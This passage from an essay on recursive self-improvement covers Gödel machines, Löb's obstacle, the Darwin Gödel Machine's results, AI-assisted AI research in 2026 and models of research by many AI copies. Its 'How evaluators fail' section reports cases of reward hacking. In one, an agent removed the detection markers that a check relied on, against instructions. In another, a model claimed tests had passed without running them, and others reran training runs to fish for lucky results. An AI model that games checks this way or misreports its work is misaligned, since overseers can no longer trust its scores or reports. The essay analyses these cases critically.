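3. M₀ adds Con(T₀) to the list of axioms in its description and builds M₁ from the result. M₁ is the same machine, except that its axioms are T₁ = T₀ + Con(T₀).
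4. M₁ does the same with T₁, and so on without end.

M₁ has all of M₀'s axioms, so it can prove everything M₀ can. It can also prove Con(T₀), which M₀ can't. The axioms of T₀ are true and therefore consistent, so Con(T₀) is true too. That means the axioms of T₁ are all true, and the same argument applies again. Every machine in the line can therefore prove strictly more than its parent. But if T₀ contained a contradiction, M₀ could already prove every statement, and none of its descendants could prove more.

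The improvement comes entirely from the added axiom. If M₀ copied its description without adding Con(T₀), every machine in the line would prove the same theorems. The rule is as mechanical as the one that raised "depth" by one in the Python program, and no machine in the line tests its offspring, but here a mathematician can prove in advance that the change always leads to more theorems.

Offspring aren't essential either, since M₀ could add each new axiom to its own list. It could also work on all the systems in turn, printing a few theorems of T₀, then a few of T₀ and T₁, then a few of T₀, T₁ and T₂. That one machine would eventually print every theorem that any member of the infinite line could prove.

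"Better" here means only that the set of provable theorems grows, and a machine that is better in this sense may be slower to reach a theorem that anyone wants. If M₁ spends half its time on consequences of the new axiom, it may take two million steps to reach a result that M₀ reaches in one million. The opposite can also happen, because stronger systems have far shorter proofs of some theorems that weaker systems can already prove, as Gödel noted in 1936. Adding axioms in this way is not recursive self-improvement, because M₁ writes its new axiom by the same procedure as M₀ did, and the extra theorems don't help it do so.

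A mathematician would also learn little from the new axioms, because anyone who trusts T₀ already believes Con(T₀). According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, anyone who accepts a set of axioms regards them as true and therefore consistent.

In 1974, Case built on Myhill's paper and showed that the pattern of reproduction has little to do with capability. He proved that for any number n, there are machines whose line ends with a sterile nth descendant, even though every machine in the line has the same computing abilities, which the designer can choose freely. Other lines return to the original machine after any chosen number of generations. Myhill's line improves steadily because of the rule he gave it.

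### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own program only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. One part of the machine works on its task, and another searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, what its designers know about its surroundings, and its goal, which is to maximize its expected reward over the rest of its running time.

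For a candidate rewrite, the search looks for a proof that

expected reward if the machine rewrites itself now > expected reward if it keeps searching.

When the machine finds a proof that a change to its program would be an improvement, it makes the change. It can change any part of the program, including the part that searches for proofs.

Suppose a machine earns one point a second and has a million seconds left. Rewriting its program would take 5,000 seconds, during which it would earn nothing, and would then raise its earnings to 1.01 points a second. The machine would earn 995,000 × 1.01 = 1,004,950 points with the rewrite and 1,000,000 without it, so the change is worth making. With only 400,000 seconds left, it would earn 398,950 points with the rewrite and 400,000 without it, so it should keep its current program.

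The comparison is stricter than this example suggests, because "keeps searching" includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber therefore argued that the machine could not get stuck as Samuel's program could. It would never accept a small improvement now if waiting for a larger one had a higher expected reward. That follows from his definitions, but it holds only relative to the axioms. If the axioms are wrong about the machine's surroundings, the machine may validly prove from them that a harmful rewrite is beneficial. It will also pass over good rewrites whose value it can't prove, as Schmidhuber acknowledged.

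The design has remained mostly theoretical. Finding proofs is difficult, but writing the axioms is probably harder, because someone would have to describe a task and its environment precisely enough to prove that a rewrite would be beneficial.

### Can a machine approve an equal successor?

A further difficulty arises when a machine wants to replace itself with a successor that will also act on proofs. The parent can't foresee every proof the successor will find, or there would be little point in building it. It needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, T, the parent must be able to prove, for each statement P that might matter,

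if T proves P, then P.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this only for those P that it can already prove outright. The result follows from Gödel's in a few steps:

1. Suppose that T proves "if T proves P, then P".
2. Make a new system, T*, by adding "P is false" to T. From the two statements together, T* proves that T does not prove P.
3. If T does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. So T* proves that T* is consistent.
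4. By Gödel's result, a consistent system can't do this. So T* is inconsistent, which means that "P is false" contradicts T. Therefore T proves P.

A parent machine that requires proof therefore can't give general approval to a successor whose proof system is as strong as its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the "Löbian obstacle" in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013).

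The parent can approve a successor with weaker axioms. T₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent, which is enough to justify relying on T₀'s proofs of claims that a single counterexample would refute, such as "this program never deletes the backup". But then each generation has weaker axioms than the one before. Myhill's machines gain stronger axioms with each generation, which is possible only because no parent has to prove that its offspring is sound.

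How much this matters for a Gödel machine depends on the rewrite. The machine can prove directly that a new routine is faster and gives the same answers as the old one, without any general claim about its successor's reasoning. A change to the proof search is harder to approve, because it affects which rewrites the machine will make later. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied a related model in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014) and found that a straightforward version could not justify even obviously safe rewrites.

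One reply is that a machine that expects to need a hundred successors could begin with T₁₀₀ and go down one level each time. This works for any fixed number of generations, but it is a poor model of a machine that is supposed to improve.

Adding an axiom that the whole system, including the axiom itself, is consistent would make the system inconsistent. An engineer could write such an axiom with the same trick that lets a program print itself, but the system could then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's result means it is inconsistent. Logicians have found exceptions among very weak systems, which give up ordinary facts of arithmetic, such as that any two numbers have a product.

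Carelessly relaxing the standard of proof also causes problems. Fallenstein and Soares describe a machine that has to press a button at some point. Each day it proves that a later version of itself will press the button, decides that it needn't do so today, and so never presses it.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways round the obstacle, but thought these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The method gradually comes to assign a high probability to the claim that its own axioms produce no contradiction in proofs up to any chosen length. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because a high probability is not a proof. However, the method is far too slow to use, and it doesn't by itself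 determine when a machine should rewrite itself.

The obstacle is serious for any machine that must prove its successors sound, but it is not a general argument against self-improvement. Samuel's program changed its own scoring thousands of times without proving anything about the result, and his engineering colleagues at IBM presumably designed a better computer without first proving that arithmetic is consistent.

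### Experience, axioms and proofs as sources of information

Each of Myhill's machines gives its offspring a statement that the parent's axioms don't imply, although the parent can write it down without any search or contact with the world. The Gödel machine, by contrast, proves only what its axioms already imply, but finding a proof may take an enormous amount of computation.

Learning from self-play resembles proof in that the rules of checkers already determine the best move in every position. A machine with unlimited time could work out that move without playing a game. Samuel put the number of choices to explore at about 10⁴⁰, which would take 10²¹ centuries even at three billion a second. Games between Alpha and Beta, two versions of his program, helped estimate part of the answer with far less computation. When the program played people, it could also learn how they play, which the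 rules do not determine.

Most machines work in surroundings that no one has reduced to rules. Whether a new cutting head stays accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre in a damp workshop depends on the steel, the moisture and the bearings. A Gödel machine could prove that the head stays accurate only if its axioms covered all of these, and someone would have to measure them first. Cutting some gears and checking them is usually easier. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later program named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, also replaces proof with testing.

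## Programs that search for better versions of themselves

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite was worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a program that rewrites itself and then tests whether the result is better. They dropped the proof requirement because, in practice, nobody can prove that a change to an AI system will help. A new tool for running tests, for example, might make a coding program better or worse, depending on the task and the language model inside.

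The Darwin Gödel Machine searches for better coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes and passes back the results. The search started from one deliberately simple agent, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools. One ran commands, and the other handled files but could edit a file only by overwriting all of it.

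The main test was SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent gets a project's code and a report, and must write a fix that passes the project's tests.

### One round of the search

The program keeps every working agent in an archive. Each round has five steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working offspring.
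2. Have another model, OpenAI's o1, read the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, and propose one general improvement.
3. Give the parent that proposal as a programming task, to carry out on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on another 50, and if it then ranks among the best, on 140 more.
5. Add the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

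The odds in step 1 come from a formula. If an agent solves a fraction a of its tasks and has n working offspring, then

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and its chance of becoming the parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once it has nine working offspring, its weight is 0.05 and the two are roughly level. The search therefore spends most of its effort on good agents without giving up on poor ones.

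### Which step produces the gain

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20 percent for the original. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements included tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing a single passage. Some later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a language model pick the best one.

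Copying takes place in step 3, before the parent edits anything. If the parent made no edits, the child would be the same program, and any difference in their scores would be luck. The gain comes from the edits, which make the child different, and from the tests, which affect how often each agent becomes a parent. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the search with one part changed. (The Polyglot scores here are for a sample of 50 tasks, so they differ from those for the full benchmark.)

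| Version of the search | Parent | Who edits the parent's code | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (original agent) | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full search | Any agent in the archive, usually a good one | The parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Top scorer only | The best agent so far | The parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Fixed editor | Any agent in the archive, usually a good one | The original agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
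| No archive | The latest working agent | The parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent wrote every change and no later agent modified itself, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. This was ordinary design search, which generates candidates, tests them and builds on the better ones. When each agent edited its own code, the score rose by 30 points. The extra 11 points are the best evidence that improved agents were better at making further improvements, because the intended difference between the two searches was that later editors could be better than the first. Self-editing also produced fewer broken agents. About 51 percent of the agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 32.5 percent when the original agent did all the editing.

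The size of this effect is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues ran the full search three times on Polyglot and got similar results each time, but for SWE-bench they give only one score per version. The full search also cost more, about $22,000 compared with $10,000 for the fixed editor. More money might have helped the fixed editor catch up, although its progress had already slowed.

The run without an archive approximates a run without an evaluator, because each working child replaced its parent regardless of its score. Over 80 rounds of reproduction with heritable changes, the agents gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot.

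This run still had part of its evaluator, because o1 used the records of failed tasks to propose changes. If those records were also removed, nothing in the loop would favour a better agent over a worse one, as long as both could edit code. The system would replicate with changes but would not tend to improve, like a line of von Neumann's machines whose gear cutters don't affect their reproduction.

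Between about half and two thirds of the children in these runs could no longer edit code at all, even though a language model's edits aren't random. Untested edits would have to be much more reliable than that before a long series of them could be expected to produce progress.

Testing doesn't explain the whole gain either, since always choosing the top scorer gave only 39.7 percent. In the line that led to the best agent, a child scored lower than its parent twice, at rounds 4 and 56. As in the Avida experiment, a search that kept only the better of two versions would have discarded a useful ancestor.

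### What never changed

Every agent in the SWE-bench run used the same frozen model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and edited only the code around it. Zhang and colleagues left the model's training alone because of the cost. The agents relied on a model they were given, much as Spiegelman's viral RNA multiplied using an enzyme that the experimenters supplied.

The benchmarks, the archive, the rule for choosing parents and o1 also stayed fixed. Keeping o1 fixed weakens the argument for recursive self-improvement. Zhang and colleagues reason that editing one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself. That is plausible for step 3, where the parent makes the change. But o1 decided what to change, so the search had little scope to get better at thinking of improvements.

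The frozen model probably also limited how high the scores could go. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 93.9 percent on SWE-bench. The gap is large, though the scores aren't strictly comparable because Zhang and colleagues used only a selection of the tasks.

The surrounding code is still useful with a newer model. Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into both their original agent and the best agent from the search. The original agent solved 19 percent of the tasks, no more than it had with the old model, while the best agent solved 59.5 percent.

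Later programs allow changes to some of the parts that were fixed in earlier ones. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which takes account of an agent's whole line of descendants when deciding where to search. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a further step, Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

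The Gödel machine, a design for self-improving software, dates from 2003, so Taylor and Dorin's 2020 statement that they knew of no serious scientific investigation of self-designing machines was too strong for software. But there was little to experiment with until language models could write competent code. Researchers can now run a program that searches for better versions of itself, remove part of the search and measure how the results change.

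The change has been much smaller for physical machines, because someone or something also has to build the new design. Building a new version of a program takes little more than saving a file, and all of the programs above rely on computers that people designed and made.

### How evaluators fail

An evaluator measures a proxy for what people want, and a search can exploit any gap between the two. Zhang and colleagues found a clear case when they gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a different goal, which was to find an agent that didn't make up output from tools it hadn't run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes did this when given very long inputs. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

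The evaluator used hidden markers to detect when a model was imitating a tool instead of using one. Whenever an agent really used a tool, its code added these markers to the record, so markers in the model's own text meant the tool use was fake. An agent's score, averaged over three tasks, could be at most 2 points.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 by reducing the problem honestly. Agent 114 got a perfect score of 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had removed the markers that the check relied on from its code, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the check found nothing. A search that chose its result by score alone would have returned agent 114.

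This kind of cheating occurred even though the researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents. The researchers report that it was more common when they left the code visible. People caught the cheating by reading what the agent had changed.

A program can also raise its score through luck, without interfering with the test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to each invent a better method for training a language model. When they struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training).

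Training results vary by chance, so a useless method can look effective to anyone who sees only its best run. If its scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be, on average, about 1.9 points above the mean. Testing the winner again on new runs or tasks helps show whether its score was due to luck. Zhang and colleagues did some of this by giving their most promising agents more tasks.

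They also tried their best agents in new settings, with mixed results. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, so it can't merely have learned the quirks of one benchmark. The agent from the Polyglot run did less well with new models. It had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored 33.3 percent, against 32.0 for the original agent. That 1.3-point difference is weak evidence that the improvements generalise, though Zhang and colleagues count it in their favour.

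An evaluator may also stop being useful when programs score close to its maximum. Import AI describes SWE-bench as effectively saturated, because a benchmark's own faulty questions and labels start to matter as scores approach 100 percent. In a search that relied on SWE-bench, a higher score would no longer show whether an agent was better or just lucky.

A 2026 survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI ranks evaluators by reliability, from formal verifiers, such as programs that check mathematical proofs, down to a model's assessment of its own work. It finds that systems with more reliable evaluators have improved themselves more. This fits the cases above, though part of the reason may be that models have also had the most training on tasks with reliable checks, such as mathematics and coding.

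### AI systems in AI research, late 2026

AI companies are trying to improve the language model itself, which the Darwin Gödel Machine left unchanged, and they increasingly use their current models to do it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to its codebase. Engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

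A test that Anthropic repeats with every new model is more informative. The model gets code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

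Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of a performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

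OpenAI's figures come from everyday work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the company's estimates for research tasks that its agents completed with nobody stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents almost certainly improved between March and October, but the mix of tasks also changed. Suppose agents complete 80 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If researchers learn what to delegate, and the share of easy tasks rises from 20 to 50 percent, the overall success rate will rise from 24 to 45 percent even if the agents don't improve.

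Neither company's figures show directly that research is going faster. The evaluation organisation METR tried to measure this at Anthropic. According to The Rundown AI, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. This is probably the most relevant number available, because it concerns the pace of improvement and comes from outside the company. But METR had no comparison group working without AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

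The results are weaker when agents have to find a new idea. In the Epoch AI experiment, two models competed with a recent method, published by human researchers, that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the method, and each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, and 15 percent after Owen and Bye allowed for how much its technique slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

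Newer models that probably knew the published method from their training data did better, but still didn't match it. Owen and Bye conclude that both coming up with ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. They also say progress has been exceptionally fast, and recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports a similar pattern. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

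Two papers and one training method are a small sample, and there is some counterevidence. OpenAI staff sampled ideas from the work on GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still decide which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

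Anthropic has some evidence that models are getting better at this kind of judgement. It deliberately selected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. The trend is encouraging for automation, but because the test used only moments when researchers had chosen poorly, it doesn't show that the models have better judgement than the researchers.

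### What counts as recursive self-improvement?

People who accept this evidence still disagree about what to call it. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet." *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI has written of "early signs" of it in today's systems. OpenAI uses "full RSI" for something it doesn't yet know how to reach safely. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that OpenAI's September report didn't spell out the abbreviation. "I think it's their new AGI," Willison (2026) wrote, comparing it with artificial general intelligence, the industry's older name for its goal.

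Zhang and colleagues instead judge self-improvement by whether the system that gets better also makes the changes. They contrast the Darwin Gödel Machine with earlier systems in which a fixed program designs other agents. On this view, the fixed-editor run was not self-improvement, even though it gained 19 points. A Claude model that writes training code for the next Claude wouldn't clearly qualify either, because its own code and weights don't change.

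There are good reasons to define recursive self-improvement narrowly. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so if any contribution to a successor counts, chip-design software has been recursively improving itself for just as long. A narrow definition also draws attention to the work that people still do. If researchers have to choose every problem and judge every result, their time may limit progress however fast the agents become.

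But a definition that requires a system to rewrite itself would exclude Good's argument, which is mostly about machines that design other machines. It could also miss a real acceleration. Anthropic argues that progress could still compound even if Claude never learns to choose good research problems, because each researcher could direct far more work. That seems possible, as long as the researchers' capacity to direct that work doesn't become the bottleneck.

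Much of the disagreement comes from confusing how much of the system can change with how much of the work people still do. The survey of 1,250 papers sorts systems roughly by these two measures. The Darwin Gödel Machine made its own changes without human approval, but it could change only the code around a frozen model. AI companies can change almost everything, including the model, but people choose the goals. The survey also separates bounded self-refinement, which levels off and is already standard in industry, from open-ended recursive self-improvement. It finds that the open-ended kind is still limited by computing power, the need for outside evidence, and the tendency of models trained on their own output to get worse.

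If recursive self-improvement means that each gain makes the system better at producing the next, it requires neither full autonomy nor self-editing. An AI company and its models, taken as one system, probably meet that definition to some degree, though no model yet meets it alone. METR's figure of 1.9 is an early attempt to measure that degree. The Darwin Gödel Machine also meets the definition in a small way, if its extra 11 points are real.

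The label matters partly because many people take it as a forecast. The introduction to *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) describes a widespread belief in the AI world that AI's growing ability to improve itself will lead to a "fast takeoff", which Naam doubts. The definition can't settle that argument, just as Good's premises don't guarantee an explosion, because further gains may become harder to find.

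## When more copies speed up improvement

Further gains in software may become harder to find, but an AI company can put more researchers on the search by copying a model that does AI research. This is the strongest argument linking replication with improvement. A person takes more than twenty years to grow up and train as a researcher, while a trained model can be copied in minutes with all its skills. Unlike copies of a gear cutter, which can only cut more gears, these copies can work on the design of their own successor.

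In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea "collective superintelligence". He defined it as a group of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many fields. No single member has to be cleverer than a person. He thought such a group would do best on problems that split into parts its members can solve and check separately.

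In a forecast for the research organisation Forethought, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled what would happen once AI systems could do all AI research themselves. Better software would let a company run more and cleverer AI researchers on the chips it already had, and those researchers would improve the software again. If this feedback loop kept accelerating, the result would be a "software intelligence explosion", which needs no new hardware. Davidson and Houlden estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. In their model, the outcome depends on how much automation initially speeds up research, how quickly the returns to further research shrink, and how far software is from the limits of efficiency.

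### A model of research by copies

Economists have a standard equation for research that also works for copies of a program. Let A be the quality of the software and N the number of copies doing research on it. The growth rate of A is

g = δ · N^λ · A^(−β),

where δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 because the easy ideas go first, so each further gain takes more effort.

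If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many copies make progress 100^0.5 = 10 times as fast. Making each copy think faster has a larger effect, because a single fast researcher can build on each result in turn and doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares having ten times as much research labour to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Giving every researcher a team of ten would add less, since ten people don't get ten times as much done as one.

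A single round of copying speeds up progress only temporarily. Suppose λ is 0.5, β is 0.4, and a company increases its research copies a hundredfold and then stops. Progress becomes ten times as fast, but it slows as the software improves. It returns to its old pace when A^0.4 has grown tenfold, which means the software is about 316 times as good as when the copying took place. The company reaches that point much sooner than it would have without the extra copies.

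For progress to keep accelerating, improvement has to pay for more copies. If software that is twice as good lets twice as many copies run on the same hardware, N is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

A^λ · A^(−β) = A^(λ−β).

This rises with A only if λ is greater than β. A small difference between the two exponents has a large effect over time. In the table below, λ is 0.5 and the first doubling of quality takes six months.

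| β | Each doubling compared with the one before | Length of the 20th doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 7% shorter | 1.6 months |
| 0.5 | The same | 6 months |
| 0.6 | 7% longer | 22 months |

In the first row, the doubling times never add up to more than about seven and a half years, however many there are, so the equation predicts infinitely good software by then. Real software would reach its limits first, so Davidson and Houlden include those limits. In the last row, the copies keep multiplying and the software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

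Nobody can observe λ and β directly, so researchers usually estimate their ratio, r = λ/β, from the past. If progress has stayed at a steady rate while the research effort grew, the growth in N^λ must have just cancelled the growth in A^β. It follows that

r = growth rate of A / growth rate of N.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes this as a common method. For example, if algorithms became three times as efficient every year while research inputs doubled, r would be ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. The threshold for an explosion is 1. Davidson and Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, so their figures leave open whether an explosion would happen.

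### Where extra copies add little

Only copies that do AI research count towards N. If a company runs a million copies of a model and 990,000 of them answer customers' questions, N is 10,000. Doubling the number that serve customers may bring in money for more chips, but it leaves N at 10,000.

Research copies also need something to experiment with. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

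software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing for experiments^0.45.

Suppose duplication reduces the labour of a hundred copies to that of ten, as it does when λ is 0.5. If the experiments get no more chips, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5.

The gain may be smaller still, because the copies run on chips that could have run experiments. If the number of chips is fixed and labour is proportional to the number running copies, the formula gives the fastest progress when 55 percent run copies and 45 percent run experiments. Raising the copies' share from 55 to 90 percent would give a company many more researchers but slow its progress by about a third.

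Copies of a model are also less varied than a group of people, who bring different training and habits to a problem. The copies have identical training, so they are likely to share blind spots, even though chance makes their answers vary. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, a hundred attempts will include at least one success 99.4 percent of the time, but if every copy fails for the same reason, a hundred attempts are no better than one. Real teams of copies presumably fall between these extremes. Giving the copies different instructions or starting points might help, as keeping varied warriors helped the search in Core War.

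### Picking out the good attempt

A 99.4 percent chance that someone on a team has the right answer is of little use if the team can't tell which answer is right. Choosing an answer at random brings the chance of being right back to 5 percent. A majority vote could do worse, since several members may give the same wrong answer.

The harder the problem, the more reliable the evaluator has to be. Suppose a test passes every correct answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones. On a problem where 5 percent of attempts succeed, about five right answers and one wrong one will pass out of every hundred attempts. On a problem where only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, about one right answer and ten wrong ones will pass out of every thousand attempts. More copies would produce more of both in the same proportion.

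The AI company Recursive ran into this with an automated research system that pursues many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. According to Turing Post's *What is Recursive Self-Improvement?*, the system worked on 235 kernels, small programs that each perform one operation on a graphics chip, and raised their average score from 0.699 to 0.754. But some candidates only looked faster because they exploited loopholes in the benchmark, so the loop had to include strict correctness checks.

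Another of Recursive's tests illustrates β. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people had cut the time from about 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds over two years, a gain of more than thirtyfold. Recursive's system set a new record of 77.5 seconds, a further gain of 3 percent.

### A thousand agents and Fermat's Last Theorem

Mathematics has an almost perfect evaluator in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that software can then verify line by line. A wrong attempt wastes some time but can't end up in the finished proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude used Lean in September to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published the original proof in 1995. Claude's version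 took 11 days and included 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Two months later, Anthropic repeated the job with a much larger team. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) calls this a toy experiment.

| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Direction | A researcher | One lead agent |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the agents generated | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
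| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

The second team finished about nine times as fast. If "dozens" means 50, the number of agents rose twentyfold. Solving 20^λ = 9.2 then gives λ = 0.74, which would be very good for a team of that size.

That figure probably overstates the benefit of more agents. The November agents used a newer model, and they started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas already proved in September. But they had no researcher to direct them and no Prove2Me, the platform that had kept track of the first project. They organised themselves through a shared database, where they claimed tasks and left notes. Without a shared record like this, more agents can make things worse. Claude's early attempts in the first project failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done.

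The computing setup also mattered. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on a single machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart. Each of the thousand agents got its own small virtual machine.

This may carry over only partly to AI research. Fermat's Last Theorem meets Bostrom's condition almost exactly, because the proof splits into thousands of statements that agents can prove and check separately. The agents also knew that a proof existed and roughly how it went, whereas someone looking for a better way to train a language model doesn't know whether one exists. Two changes to a training method may each help alone but fail together, while a proved lemma stays proved whatever anyone adds to it. The only sure test of a training method is to train a large model with it, which takes far more computing than checking a lemma.

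Some parts of AI research are close to the mathematical case. One is making code run faster, because the result can be checked with a clock and a set of correctness tests, though Recursive's loophole-seeking kernels show that such tests need care. The agents that outdid two human researchers on Anthropic's supervision question also had a score to aim at. Their computing cost about $18,000, according to Turing Post. These results make it likely that copies will speed up the measurable parts of research, but they are much weaker evidence that copies will help choose its direction. The Fermat proof itself did not make Claude more capable, and it won't unless Anthropic trains later models on it.

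Teams without a clear structure do worse. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) found that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a definite request and result, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shared a resource, such as a budget, on behalf of different users. In all four simulated settings, the group got worse results when every user had an agent than when one agent served everybody. Some teams stalled as they grew. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped when the agents shared a budget.

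Copies in a research laboratory would normally share a goal, so they may do better than *Worse Together* suggests. But a laboratory's projects compete for the same chips, and an agent that argues for its own project is in much the same position as one that represents a user.

### The argument from computing power

Many sceptics think that the supply of chips for experiments, not of researchers, limits the pace of improvement. If a serious test of an idea takes 1,000 chips for a week, a company with 10,000 chips for experiments can run ten tests a week. A million extra research copies could propose many more ideas, but the company could not test them any faster.

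In an October 2026 Gladstone AI report cited by Turing Post, Jeremie and Edouard Harris describe how AI companies test ideas in a series of increasingly expensive experiments. Small tests eliminate most ideas, and the rest go on to larger tests. If copies produce more ideas and the budget stays the same, each idea gets a smaller test. Small tests are an unreliable way to evaluate ideas because an improvement on a small model may disappear on a large one.

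Extra copies can speed up improvement by choosing better tests, even when the number of tests is fixed. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run ten tests a week. If one idea in fifty works, it will find a good one about every five weeks. If the extra copies think each proposal through, catch the errors and raise the odds to one in ten, the lab will find one about every week, a fivefold gain from labour alone. But even if the copies judged ideas perfectly, the lab could confirm only ten a week.

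Another reply is that better software reduces the computing each test needs. If a new training method needs half the computing to reach the same result, the company can run twenty tests a week on the chips that used to run ten. Chips still limit the number of tests, but that limit rises as research succeeds. How much it rises depends on whether researchers can keep testing on models of the same size. If they have to test each idea on models as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing, the bigger tests use up the savings.

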